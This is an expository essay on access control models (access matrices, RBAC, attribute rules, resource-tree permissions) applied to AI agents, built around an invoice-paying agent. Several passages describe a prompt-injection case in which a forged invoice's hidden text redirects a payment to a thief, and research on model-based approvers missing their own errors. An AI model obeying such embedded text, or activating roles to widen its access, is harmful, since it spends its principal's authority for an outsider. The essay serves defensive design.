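# Role-Based Access Control and Usage Control Applied to AI Agent Permissions

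## What access control decides and what an AI agent adds

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may do what to which resources. A bank uses it to let a teller look up a balance but not change an interest rate, and an operating system uses it to keep one user out of another's files. Its basic ideas date from the early 1970s, when people had begun to share computers. Two of the most influential later models come from Ravi Sandhu and his colleagues: role-based access control (1996), which attaches permissions to job roles, and usage control (2004), which keeps checking a permission while someone is using it.

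Early access control systems were designed for people and for programs whose steps a programmer had written in advance. An AI agent is a third kind of requester, a language model with software around it (instructions, memory, tools) that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal.

Suppose an accounts clerk gives the month's supplier invoices to such an agent, which then works for her for 30 days. It has five tools, which let it read mail, read the ledger, prepare a payment, release a payment and send mail. The company requires a manager's approval for any payment over $10,000 and caps the month's total payments at $50,000. A grant is the authority the clerk gives the agent for the task, together with its conditions.

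### The access matrix

The simplest record of who may do what is a table. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, drew one with a row for each domain, his word for a context in which a running process has certain powers, and a column for each object that needs protecting, such as a file, a terminal or another process. Each cell lists the kinds of access that the row has to the column. Later authors mostly label the rows with subjects. A subject is the running process or session that makes requests for a principal, and a principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority a system can represent and limit. A permission is an approval of one kind of access to one or more resources. For the invoice agent, a small access matrix might look like this:

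| Subject | Mailbox | Ledger | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's session | read, send | read, write | prepare, release |
| Manager's session | | read | approve |
| Agent's session | read, send | read | prepare, release |

The agent has its own row even though it works for the clerk. Sandhu and Samarati, in *Access Control* (1994), point out that one user may sign on as different subjects at different times, such as one for each of two projects, depending on which privileges she wants to use. They add that an organisation may trust a cleared employee not to leak secrets, but the programs she runs do not merit the same degree of trust, which is a reason to keep her rights separate from theirs. In this example, the clerk can therefore correct the ledger, but the agent can only read it.

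The rights over payments are more specific than "read" and "write". Sandhu and Samarati give the example of a bank account, where the rights are inquiry, credit and debit. A debit reads the old balance and writes a new one, but a user with the debit right can do this only through the program that performs debits. The agent's tools work the same way. The payment system carries out a release, and the agent never writes to the bank's records.

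In a real company the matrix would be enormous and mostly empty, so systems store it in pieces. Storing it by column gives each object an access control list, such as the payment system's list of everyone who may release payments. Storing it by row gives each subject a capability list of what it may do. As Sandhu and Samarati explain, the choice determines which questions are easy to answer. The payment system's list shows at once who can release money, but finding everything an agent can do, which is what one would most like to know about it, requires checking the list of every object in the company.

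The table can't represent either of the company's limits. A cell can hold "release", but whether the manager has to approve depends on the amount requested, and whether a payment exceeds the monthly limit depends on what the agent has already paid. Six payments of $9,000 are each below the manager's threshold but total $54,000. Later access control models add such conditions.

### Checking every request

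To use the matrix, the system must know which row applies. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether to allow it. Lampson illustrates authentication with a system in which processes communicate only by messages, and the system puts the sender's number at the front of each one. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The sender cannot alter the first number, so the receiver can rely on it. The receiver must still decide which of process 6389's requests to carry out.

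Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, make the same distinction for agents, which may hold a valid token (a digital credential) and still lack the authority for a particular request. They add that different parties can play different roles in a request. In the invoice case, the clerk asked for the work, the agent picks the payment, the software around the model holds the credential, and the bank receives a request that looks like any other. The clerk may be tempted to give the agent her own password. Sandhu and Samarati, in *Authentication, Access Control, and Intrusion Detection*, saw people sharing passwords with each other, sometimes because a system offered no convenient way to delegate, and they identify the loss of accountability as the problem. If the agent signs on as the clerk, no one can tell from the logs which of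 them released a payment.

Some component has to compare each request with the matrix. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, calls it the reference monitor. His panel, working for the US Air Force, worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts who write programs to get at other people's data. A barrier around the computer doesn't stop someone who is already inside it, so the defence had to operate where programs run. The panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to check every reference, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

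Commercial systems of the day did badly. The panel's example was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell machine. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the supervisor, the program that handled input and output for users, ran with that check suspended. The supervisor was also too large to count as the reference monitor itself, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

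By the same standard, a language model is poorly suited to checking its own requests, since nobody can yet analyse one completely. The check belongs in ordinary software outside the model, at an enforcement point, the component that blocks or allows a request according to the policy decision. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which a reference monitor at a boundary validates each request from an untrusted system against the policy.

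Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every protected object. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and the checks must also apply during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Designers should be sceptical of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Least privilege requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Their main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

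Two more of the eight principles apply to the invoice example. Under fail-safe defaults, the empty cell in the manager's row means no access. Requiring the manager to approve large payments is an example of separation of privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder compare to the two keys of a safe-deposit box. With this separation, a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to defeat the protection.

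Someone also has to fill in the matrix. The US standards institute NIST defines discretionary access control as a system in which the owner of an object decides who has access to it, and mandatory access control as one in which a central authority decides and users cannot change access rights. The clerk might be allowed to decide who reads her mailbox, but she cannot waive the $10,000 rule.

### How an agent makes a request

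The clerk types a goal, such as "pay this month's supplier invoices". The software passes it to the model along with the standing instructions and each tool's name, purpose and required details. The model produces text, some of which is a tool call, a structured request for an outside system to read, write, send or run something, such as reading the unread mail in the invoices folder. The software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

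Suppose that text now includes an invoice. The model proposes checking the ledger to see whether the company ordered the goods. The returned entry matches the invoice, so the model next proposes preparing a payment, with a supplier, an amount and an account number filled in, and then proposes releasing it. If the ledger had contained no such order, the model might have proposed emailing the supplier instead. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

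At each turn the model only produces text. A payment happens when software acts on that text, so an enforcement point can sit between the proposal and its execution. Surapani and colleagues base their whole analysis on this moment. They include harmless look-ups as well as payments, since both need authority even if their consequences differ. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools act on the world.

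There is some disagreement about how much to check. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends complete mediation to every step of the agent's reasoning loop. For permissions, the tool call seems the better unit to check, because reasoning that never leads to a call changes nothing in the ledger or at the bank. The harder cases involve effects beyond the call itself. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a single action can set off effects across several tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the initial request may not cover them all.

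### Where an agent departs from ordinary software

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* presents its design as applying the 1975 principles, unchanged, to a new setting. The principles do seem unchanged, but agents make them much harder to satisfy. Zhou and Zhang describe conventional distributed software as having code that fixes which component calls which, and control logic that stays separate from untrusted data. Agents lack both features, and they also leave work pending for long periods.

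When the clerk grants permissions, nobody knows which steps the agent will take, because it discovers what it needs as it works. Different ways of reaching the same goal can also require different permissions. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that prepares a report from company records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service run by an outside party. Permission to read the records does not include permission to send them there, so a finished report doesn't prove that the assistant stayed within its authority.

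This makes least privilege hard to apply to an agent. An engineer can read an ordinary program's code and list the files it opens. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that a language model can compute so many kinds of function that it represents all possible programs at once, so there is no single program whose needs anyone could list. The same paper says that in practice an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Providers advise users to enable tools only as needed, which leaves users to apply least privilege by hand. Even a short list of tools can allow too much. The invoice agent has only five, but permission to "send mail" lets it email the whole ledger to a stranger as well as send a query to a supplier.

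Incoming mail adds another problem because the clerk's goal, the company's instructions and messages from strangers all end up in the model's context, the text it works from. In Lampson's message system, the receiver could rely on the number at the front of a message because the sender could not change it. Software can label the passages in a model's context, but a label does not guarantee that the model will treat a stranger's sentence only as information. Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction.

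Suppose an emailed invoice for $9,500 includes an instruction in small type to pay today, using a new account number because the supplier has changed banks. The agent may read mail, prepare payments and release them, and the amount is under the manager's threshold. The matrix permits every call, and the money goes to a thief. An outsider has used the clerk's authority by writing text that the agent followed. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a weakness of the model. The attack comes through the mailbox, which is also a resource that the matrix protects.

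An agent that pays invoices has to read them for the amounts and due dates, even though a forged invoice can fool it, as it can a human clerk. Zhou and Zhang argue that information may influence a decision without granting authority. Under this rule, the invoice can supply the amount and a trusted supplier directory can supply the account number, but neither can approve a payment that the agent's grant does not cover. To enforce the rule, the system has to track where each piece of text came from and what each source may influence. A narrower grant also helps, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* concludes that least privilege, though a necessary defence against prompt injection, needs a further layer that separates instructions from data.

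Timing also matters, because a check on the call that started the work cannot catch problems that arise later. Suppose the manager approves a $14,000 payment on day 4 for release on day 20, and the company cancels the order on day 12. The approval is still in the agent's records on day 20, so the agent could still release the payment. Or suppose the agent releases a payment and the bank's confirmation never arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the money has left, so it tries again and pays the supplier twice. Zhou and Zhang describe the general form of both cases: a withdrawn approval that should invalidate a queued action, and a retry that repeats an operation whose outcome is unknown. They add a third, in which a second agent continues its part of the job after the first has changed the plan.

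Saltzer and Schroeder had already described a smaller version of this problem, in which an owner revokes a user's access to a file while the user is reading it. Letting the user finish may expose something the owner has just realised is sensitive, but cutting him off at once may ruin his work. They offered no general rule for choosing, but they judged that provisions for such changes matter at least as much as the static record of who may do what.

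## Role-based access control when the user is an agent

Keeping an access matrix up to date takes a lot of work in a large company, because every new hire, promotion and new program changes many cells. Role-based access control (RBAC) saves much of that work by granting permissions to roles based on job functions, then assigning people to those roles. An administrator gives the role "payments clerk" its permissions once, and afterwards mostly adds or removes people. Companies had used versions of RBAC since the 1970s without agreeing on a definition. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) defined it precisely in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. They reasoned that roles are a more stable basis for policy than individual people, because an organisation's activities change less often than its staff.

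Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn (1999), in *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference Implementation Within a Corporate Intranet*, show that roles reduce the number of entries needed to assign permissions. Linking |U| people directly to |P| permissions takes |U| × |P| entries, while linking both to a role takes |U| + |P|. For twelve clerks who each need the same twenty permissions, that is 240 entries without a role and 32 with one.

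Roles also make it easier to find out what someone can do, which is slow with access control lists. Sandhu and his co-authors wanted a role's members and its permissions to be about equally easy to look up, so a role groups both people and permissions.

### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

The base model has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). The user assignment relation, UA ⊆ U × R, records which users belong to which roles, and the permission assignment relation, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions belong to which roles. Both relations are many-to-many.

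To do any work, a user opens a session. The function user(s) gives the one user to whom session s belongs, and this stays fixed until the session ends. The function roles(s) gives the roles that are active in the session. They must be roles the user belongs to, and they can change as she works. The session then has the union of the permissions of its active roles:

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) }

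Suppose the clerk in the invoice example belongs to three roles. Office Staff lets her read and send mail, Bookkeeper lets her read and write the ledger, and Payments Clerk lets her prepare and release payments. If she activates only Office Staff and Bookkeeper, her session has four permissions and no program running in it can move money. If she also activates Payments Clerk, the session has six.

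Activating a role can only add permissions. Sandhu (1996) explains in *Rationale for the RBAC96 Family of Access Control Models* that the models leave out negative permissions, which deny access, because they cause trouble when combined with positive ones. If one of an agent's roles lets it release payments, a company therefore can't cancel that permission by giving the agent another role that forbids it.

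A session is what the previous section called a subject. An agent could be a session that belongs to the clerk or a user in its own right. Sandhu and his co-authors write that one could extend the concept of a user to intelligent autonomous agents, including robots and even networks of computers, but for simplicity they take a user to be a human being. In the *Rationale*, Sandhu defines a user as a human being or an autonomous agent. The sets and functions work equally well either way, but some of the model's safeguards depend on facts about people, such as having one body and some self-restraint.

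### Hierarchies, constraints and the NIST standard

Sandhu and his co-authors call the base model RBAC0 and extend it in two independent directions. RBAC1 adds role hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. In their medical example, a primary-care physician inherits the permissions of a physician, who inherits those of a health-care provider. A user can also activate any role junior to her own. If the company creates a Ledger Reader role below Bookkeeper, the clerk can open a session that can read the ledger but not write to it, and no one has to assign her the new role.

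RBAC2 adds constraints, which are rules that determine whether a configuration is acceptable. The best-known constraint makes two roles, such as purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, mutually exclusive, so that no user can belong to both. Other constraints cap the number of members in a role, require membership of one role before another, or limit how many sessions a user can have open. Constraints can also apply to permissions. For example, a company might let only one of two mutually exclusive roles have permission to issue checks. RBAC3 combines hierarchies and constraints.

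The 1996 paper leaves open whether a senior role may inherit from two mutually exclusive roles. Ferraiolo and his colleagues at NIST prove that under their rules such a role can have no members. So once a company declares any two roles mutually exclusive, nobody can belong to a role that inherits from all the others. This would rule out an all-purpose "company agent" role, which a hurried administrator might otherwise create.

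NIST researchers and Sandhu later merged their models into a proposal that became a US national standard, INCITS 359, in 2004. The standard has a core of users, roles, permissions and sessions, and a system can add role hierarchies and two kinds of separation of duty. For static separation, an administrator names a set of roles and a number n, and no user may belong to n or more of them. Dynamic separation applies the same kind of limit to the roles active in a session. The dynamic rule in the 1999 NIST paper is stricter in that it covers all of a user's sessions together. This matters little for a clerk at one desk but more for an agent, which can easily run fifty sessions at once.

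### Assigning roles to the invoice agent

The simplest choice is to let the agent inherit all the clerk's roles. It runs in one of her sessions with every role active, so it can read and send mail, read and write to the ledger, and prepare and release payments. The job needs all of these permissions except writing to the ledger. The agent is supposed to check each invoice against an order in the ledger before it pays. If it can also write to the ledger, an instruction hidden in a forged invoice could lead it to enter a matching order first, and the check would then succeed.

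In ServiceNow's workflow software, agents automatically inherit all the roles of the user who invokes them unless an administrator turns on role masking, according to the company's guide *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026).

The company could instead make the agent a user with its own role, Invoice Agent. Suppose the payroll team uses the same agent, so the administrator also lets the role read the payroll ledger. The agent can now read and send mail, read the ledger and the payroll ledger, and prepare and release payments. It can no longer write to the ledger, and the administrator can distinguish its actions from the clerk's in the logs. But the clerk, who isn't allowed to see salaries, can ask the agent for them. A trainee who may prepare payments but not release them could have the agent release them.

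ServiceNow offers this arrangement under the name "AI user". Its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes an AI user as necessary when an agent needs privileges that the person invoking it lacks. Role masking doesn't apply to an AI user. Who may invoke such an agent matters a great deal, because anyone who can invoke it can use its extra privileges.

Under the third arrangement, the agent gets only the permissions that the clerk and the Invoice Agent role share: reading mail, sending mail, reading the ledger, preparing payments and releasing payments. This excludes ledger writing, which the agent's role lacks, and payroll, which the clerk lacks.

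| Permission | Inherits the clerk's roles | Has its own role | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | yes | yes | yes |
| Send mail | yes | yes | yes |
| Read ledger | yes | yes | yes |
| Write ledger | yes | no | no |
| Read payroll ledger | no | yes | no |
| Prepare payment | yes | yes | yes |
| Release payment | yes | yes | yes |

The 1996 definitions cannot directly express the last column. Each session belongs to exactly one user, and its permissions are a union, whereas the intersection depends on two parties. A system has to compute the intersection separately and then limit the session to the result.

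It also matters whether the system intersects permissions or roles. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) describes intersecting roles, where the platform keeps only those of the invoking user's roles that are also on the agent's list of permitted roles. With the clerk's three original roles, this method can't give the agent read-only access to the ledger, because the only role that lets it read the ledger, Bookkeeper, also lets it write to it. The method works only once the company has split off a Ledger Reader role and the clerk holds it.

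For an agent working on one person's behalf, the intersection looks like the best default, because neither the clerk nor the agent can use the other to gain access. It doesn't stop the forged $9,500 invoice from the previous section, because all three arrangements allow every call that attack needs. Access control gets more complicated when the agent delegates work to other agents.

### Who should activate the roles

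In RBAC0, users choose which of their roles to activate in a session. Sandhu and his co-authors say this supports least privilege, since someone with a powerful role can leave it off until she needs it. Sandhu adds in the *Rationale* that distinguishing a user from her sessions is useful in the base model only if users are disciplined about which roles they activate.

If an agent is allowed to activate any of its roles at any time, then for security purposes it always has all their permissions. Keeping the Payments Clerk role inactive would still prevent some accidents, such as the agent mistakenly releasing a payment while sorting mail. It wouldn't stop an injected instruction to make a payment, because the attacker can also include an instruction to activate the role first.

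Sandhu considered changing active roles sensitive enough to need a trusted path, a channel which guarantees that the request comes from the user herself and not from a program acting on her behalf. The invoice agent is such a program, so by this standard it shouldn't be able to activate roles. The software that opens the session should activate them according to the clerk's grant. If the agent needs another role, it can ask, and the clerk can confirm on a screen the agent can't operate. Letting the agent drop roles on its own seems harmless, since that only reduces its access.

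Assigning roles gives more power than activating them. The 1996 model separates administrative permissions, such as adding a user to a role, from ordinary ones, and allows only administrative roles to hold them. The invoice agent should have no administrative permissions, because it could use them to assign itself more powerful roles.

ServiceNow's platform applies its masks in a fixed order, first for the whole workflow, then for the agent, and finally for some individual tools. The administrator who configured the masks, rather than the model, therefore chooses the roles.

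Another problem with switching roles in the middle of a session is that text read under the first role stays in the agent's context. If a system let the agent read the month's mail under Office Staff, then deactivated that role and activated Payments Clerk, the agent would lose access to the mailbox, but the forged invoice could still influence the payment. Two sessions with separate contexts would work better, provided that the first passes on only a few fixed fields, such as the supplier's name, the amount and the due date.

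Long jobs also cause difficulties. Suppose the clerk goes on leave on day 12 and a colleague takes over. A session's user can't change under the 1996 model, though Sandhu noticed that in many applications people handed long sessions to one another without logging out. He thought a properly engineered system should let work continue across several security sessions. For the invoice agent, that means closing the clerk's session, opening one for her colleague, and carrying over the unfinished work as data. If the colleague isn't allowed to release payments, the intersection no longer includes that permission, so the agent can't release them either.

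### Separation of duty between two copies of a model

If one person can both prepare and approve a payment, she can pay herself. Under separation of duty, she would need an accomplice. In an example from Ferraiolo and his colleagues, static separation stops a bank teller from also being an auditor. In their example of dynamic separation, a cashier may also belong to the cashier supervisor role, which can acknowledge corrections to an open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, she has to drop the cashier role and close her drawer.

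Suppose the company's manager takes too long to approve payments over $10,000, so the company sets up a second agent to approve them. It runs on the same language model as the first, with its own account and instructions to be critical. The company declares Payments Clerk and Payments Approver mutually exclusive and gives each agent one role, which satisfies static separation of duty.

This arrangement does protect the company against some failures. A thief with the first agent's credential can prepare a large payment but can't approve it. If a software fault turns $14,000 into $140,000, the second agent has a chance to catch the error. If that agent sees only the supplier, the amount and the account number, text hidden in an invoice may never reach it. And since a model's output can vary from run to run, the second agent might catch a chance mistake by the first.

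Separating duties between two agents may not protect against mistakes that come from the model itself. Sandhu and his co-authors warn that separation breaks down if one individual has two user identifiers, and they require a one-to-one match between identifiers and human beings. Two copies of one model have separate accounts but the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so an invoice that misleads one could easily mislead the other. For such errors, the two agents resemble one individual with two identifiers, and the RBAC system cannot detect this.

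Dynamic separation is weaker still for a single agent that holds both roles. It could prepare a payment on day 3, switch roles, and approve the same payment on day 4 without having both roles active at once. The cashier has to close her drawer before she switches, so she finishes one job before starting the other, but the agent's memory and unfinished payments carry over. To block this, the system needs a rule that whoever prepared a payment can't approve it, which means checking the payment's record as well as roles. In the web software that Ferraiolo and his colleagues built, dynamic separation also applied to a user on only one server, so a user could have conflicting roles active on two servers.

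#### Do copies make the same mistakes?

The closest measurement comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six fairly small vision-language models questions about medical images, collected the wrong answers, and had each model judge all of them, including its own. Each judgement took place in a fresh context that didn't show which model had written the answer, much as an approving agent would work in its own session.

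All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, even after accounting for differences in how leniently models judge and how convincing their errors are. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. A model that accepted half of other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

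When the models checked their own work in the main test, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. If the preparing agent gets 20 of 1,000 payments wrong, an approver that misses 10% of errors would let 2 through, while one that misses 71% would let through about 14. The test used medical images rather than invoices, so the 14 is not a forecast, but it shows how much the benefit of a second check can shrink.

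An approver told to work out the payment for itself before looking at what the first agent prepared may still repeat the first agent's error. Jin and colleagues tested the equivalent by hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases with a known wrong answer, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it.

Larger models have also had some trouble catching their own errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three leading models of 2025 on checking individual steps of difficult mathematics, and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own solutions. All three models spotted the errors of the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4, more easily than those of the other two.

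#### Would a different model help?

The natural remedy is to run the approver on another company's model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from their own family, and that strong reasoning models gained most from a checker in a different family. Checkers also accepted wrong solutions more often when their own solutions were generally more similar to those of the model they were checking.

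Models from different companies do not make fully independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. On a second set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer, but also when they were more accurate, even if their developers differed. A company that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

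Results from 2026 are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for pairs of models that fail more independently. They compressed the writings of 38 models in pairs to measure how much structure the texts shared, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Excess agreement on wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance, was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and about half that, 0.086, among the least similar.

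Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where one tempting option can lead every model to the same wrong answer. Choosing a wrong answer also isn't quite the same as approving it when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues linked the two by using one model's answers to grade another's. The grader marked shared errors as correct and so overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider.

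*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment on agents' actions that gives less reason for optimism about switching models. Fixed rules and a language model both checked the actions that agents proposed. For two agents, one of which was itself Gemma-4-31B, the researchers replaced the checking model, Gemma-4-31B, with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rate of high-severity errors rose by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 8.4, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The new checker blocked about half as many actions as the old one, which suggests that how readily a checker blocks actions can matter as much as who made it.

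These results suggest that a second copy is a reasonable guard against stolen credentials and chance slips, but a poor substitute for the manager. Jin and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to find one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, rather than give a general verdict. The model then looked at that detail without knowing which answer was at stake. In a first trial, this caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

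For a payment, the corresponding detail is often something like whether the account number matches the supplier directory, which ordinary software can check without a model. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, builds such an approver from fixed rules that run outside the model, and accepts that it will refuse some legitimate tasks.

### How narrow a role should be

Surapani and colleagues object that role membership is too coarse for decisions about single tool calls. Their example is a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should vary with the user, the customer relationship, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. If the role includes issuing refunds, an agent handling one customer's complaint can issue refunds to every other customer. Human assistants often have the same excess access, but they work slowly and can lose their jobs for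 misusing it. An agent may follow an instruction in a customer's message and repeat the mistake across hundreds of accounts before anyone checks.

One reply is to keep the same roles but narrow their permissions. The 1996 model treats permissions as symbols whose meaning depends on the system, so a permission can cover a whole network or one field of one record. Instead of "send mail", the Invoice Agent role could have "send mail to an address in the supplier directory", with the mail program checking the address. This would stop the agent from emailing the ledger to a stranger. It works for limits a programmer can build into the tool beforehand, but not for limits that depend on which customer's ticket is open that afternoon.

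The company could also split the role into narrower ones. If refunds depend on five regions, three kinds of customer, two levels of sensitivity and four ticket states, covering every combination takes 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 120 roles for a single job. Administrators call this role explosion. Sandhu and his co-authors already expected large systems to have hundreds or thousands of roles, and called managing them a formidable task.

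Another option is a role that exists for one task, such as "invoices, October, this clerk", and expires when the task ends. This comes closer to least privilege, and nobody has to remember to remove the agent's access. But a role used by only one agent takes more entries than assigning its permissions directly. With five permissions, the role takes 1 + 5 = 6 entries instead of 5. If 30 clerks' agents share the role, it takes 30 + 5 = 35 entries instead of 150.

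Software can create and delete task-bound roles, but somebody still has to be able to say what each one allowed and whether it should have. Thirty clerks with a new role each month would produce 360 roles a year. Sandhu and his co-authors cite a NIST study of 28 organisations in which the permissions of a role changed slowly compared with its membership. The study also found it desirable for administrators to add and remove members without having the authority to create roles. Task-bound roles make role creation a daily routine. If the agent's own software creates them, it needs the administrative permissions that the model is meant to keep away from ordinary users.

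It is probably sensible to stop at one role for each recurring job, with permissions as narrow as the tools can enforce. Attribute rules, which the system evaluates at each call, can cover the customer, the case and the amount. For example, the support assistant's role allows it to issue refunds, and a rule determines whether it may issue each one. Surapani and colleagues take a similar view, with roles handling broad entitlements within a mixture of access control models.

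Even a well-chosen role does not control the order in which an agent performs operations. Sandhu and his co-authors write that controlling sequences of operations lies outside RBAC, though others can build such controls on top of it. Their example is a purchase requisition, which has to go through several steps before it can lead to an order. In the *Rationale*, Sandhu explains that such dependencies were not yet well understood and that, without clear limits, RBAC could come to mean every kind of security question. The Invoice Agent role therefore lets the agent release a payment without first looking at the ledger, and release the same payment again the next day.

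## Rules over attributes and resources, checked at each call

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request with a rule about the subject, the resource, the action and the circumstances. The Invoice Agent role either lets the agent release payments or doesn't, whereas an attribute rule can allow one payment and refuse the next. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC for US federal agencies.

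An attribute is a name with a value, such as "role = Invoice Agent" or "amount = $8,200". Someone assigns attributes to subjects and to objects, the guide's word for resources. Environment conditions, such as the time or the current threat level, belong to neither. A rule is a Boolean function of these values, so it returns either true or false. Older models are special cases that test a single attribute. An access control list tests the subject's identity, and RBAC tests the subject's role.

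Testing several attributes at once avoids the role explosion described in the previous section. The support assistant's refunds required 120 roles, one for each combination of region, customer, sensitivity and ticket state. An attribute system needs only 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14 values, and each rule includes only the relevant ones.

### A rule for releasing payments

For the invoice agent, the company could permit a release only when this expression is true:

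A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D ∧ (E ∨ F) ∧ G

∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the letters stand for the conditions in the table. The table applies the rule to an ordinary invoice for $8,200 and to the forged invoice for $9,500, in which a thief copied a real supplier's name and a real order but gave his own account number.

| Condition | Source of the value | $8,200 invoice | Forged $9,500 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
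| A: the subject has the Invoice Agent role | identity system | true | true |
| B: the payment is prepared and not yet released | payment system | true | true |
| C: the ledger shows an open order for this supplier and amount | ledger | true | true |
| D: the account number matches the supplier's entry | supplier directory | true | **false** |
| E: the amount is at most $10,000 | payment record | true | true |
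| F: a manager has approved the payment | approval system | false | false |
| G: the clerk's grant is still in force | grant record and clock | true | true |

The ordinary invoice passes because it is too small to need approval and meets every other condition. The forged invoice fails only on the account number. All three ways of assigning roles in the previous section would have allowed the forgery.

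The rule also deals with some of the timing problems from earlier. The company cancelled the order for the $14,000 payment on day 12. On day 20 the manager's approval still exists, so F is true, but C is now false and the system refuses the payment. If the agent tries to release the same prepared payment twice, B is false the second time. The rule would still allow a duplicate if the agent prepared a new payment for the same invoice while the order was open, so a careful company would also compare invoice numbers. The agent no longer has to remember to check the ledger before paying, because the system checks it. The $50,000 monthly cap is harder to enforce because it needs a running total that changes with every payment. Usage control handles such totals.

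When the agent proposes a release, the enforcement point holds the call and sends a request to a policy decision point. The decision point evaluates the rule using values that a policy information point fetches from the ledger, the directory and the other sources. The enforcement point then passes or blocks the call. These components can run on different machines, and Hu and colleagues allow a system to save time by fetching attributes in advance or keeping copies of them. Doing so for the order's status would be a mistake, because a copy made on day 11 would still show the order as open on day 20. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of shortcut.

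In this definition, operations have no attributes. "Release" is one of a fixed set of operations, and the amount is an attribute of the prepared payment. XACML, a policy language that the guide cites as consistent with ABAC, allows actions to have attributes. The difference is small when the agent prepares each payment before releasing it. But if a tool paid in one step, there would be no prepared payment to check, and the rule would have to use the details in the call itself.

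An ABAC system's permissions are harder to determine in advance. Hu and colleagues warn that, to list everyone who can reach an object, a company might have to simulate the request for every known subject. What the invoice agent may do also depends on invoices that haven't arrived yet. Keeping the role as condition A helps because a subject without the role can't release any payment, whatever the other attributes are. Hu and colleagues also caution that maintaining attributes and rules can cost more than it saves, and they recommend starting with objects that an organisation has already defined and documented well. Payments probably meet that standard, but the contents of a mailbox don't.

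### Permissions on resources

A rule about the release tool does not cover the bank's website, where the agent might make the same payment by clicking a button. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools, so one permission covers both routes. Sharma and Grossman object that current systems give an agent all of an application's programming interface (API) or none of it. An agent that only needs to add a calendar event can then read and change every other event.

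In AC4A, a permission pairs an action with a place in a tree of resources. A calendar's tree might run from years to months to days, so permission to read Year(2026)::Month(June) covers every day of that month. These names have no built-in meaning in AC4A, so each application must supply its trees, its list of actions and two functions. The permission function determines which permissions a call needs, and the difference function determines what part of them a granted permission doesn't cover.

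Imagine that the company's ledger has a similar tree and the clerk lets the agent read October 2026. While looking for an order, the agent calls for all entries from 20 September to 10 October. AC4A intercepts the call, and the permission function uses the dates to work out that it needs permission to read both months. AC4A then subtracts what the agent has:

{September, October} − {October} = {September}

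Something remains, so AC4A blocks the call and shows the clerk that permission for September is missing. If she grants it, nothing remains and the call will succeed when the agent repeats it. AC4A does the subtraction separately for each action, so permission to write to September wouldn't replace the missing permission to read it. The difference function can safely overstate what remains, though this causes some needless refusals. If it understates what remains, the agent gets access that nobody granted.

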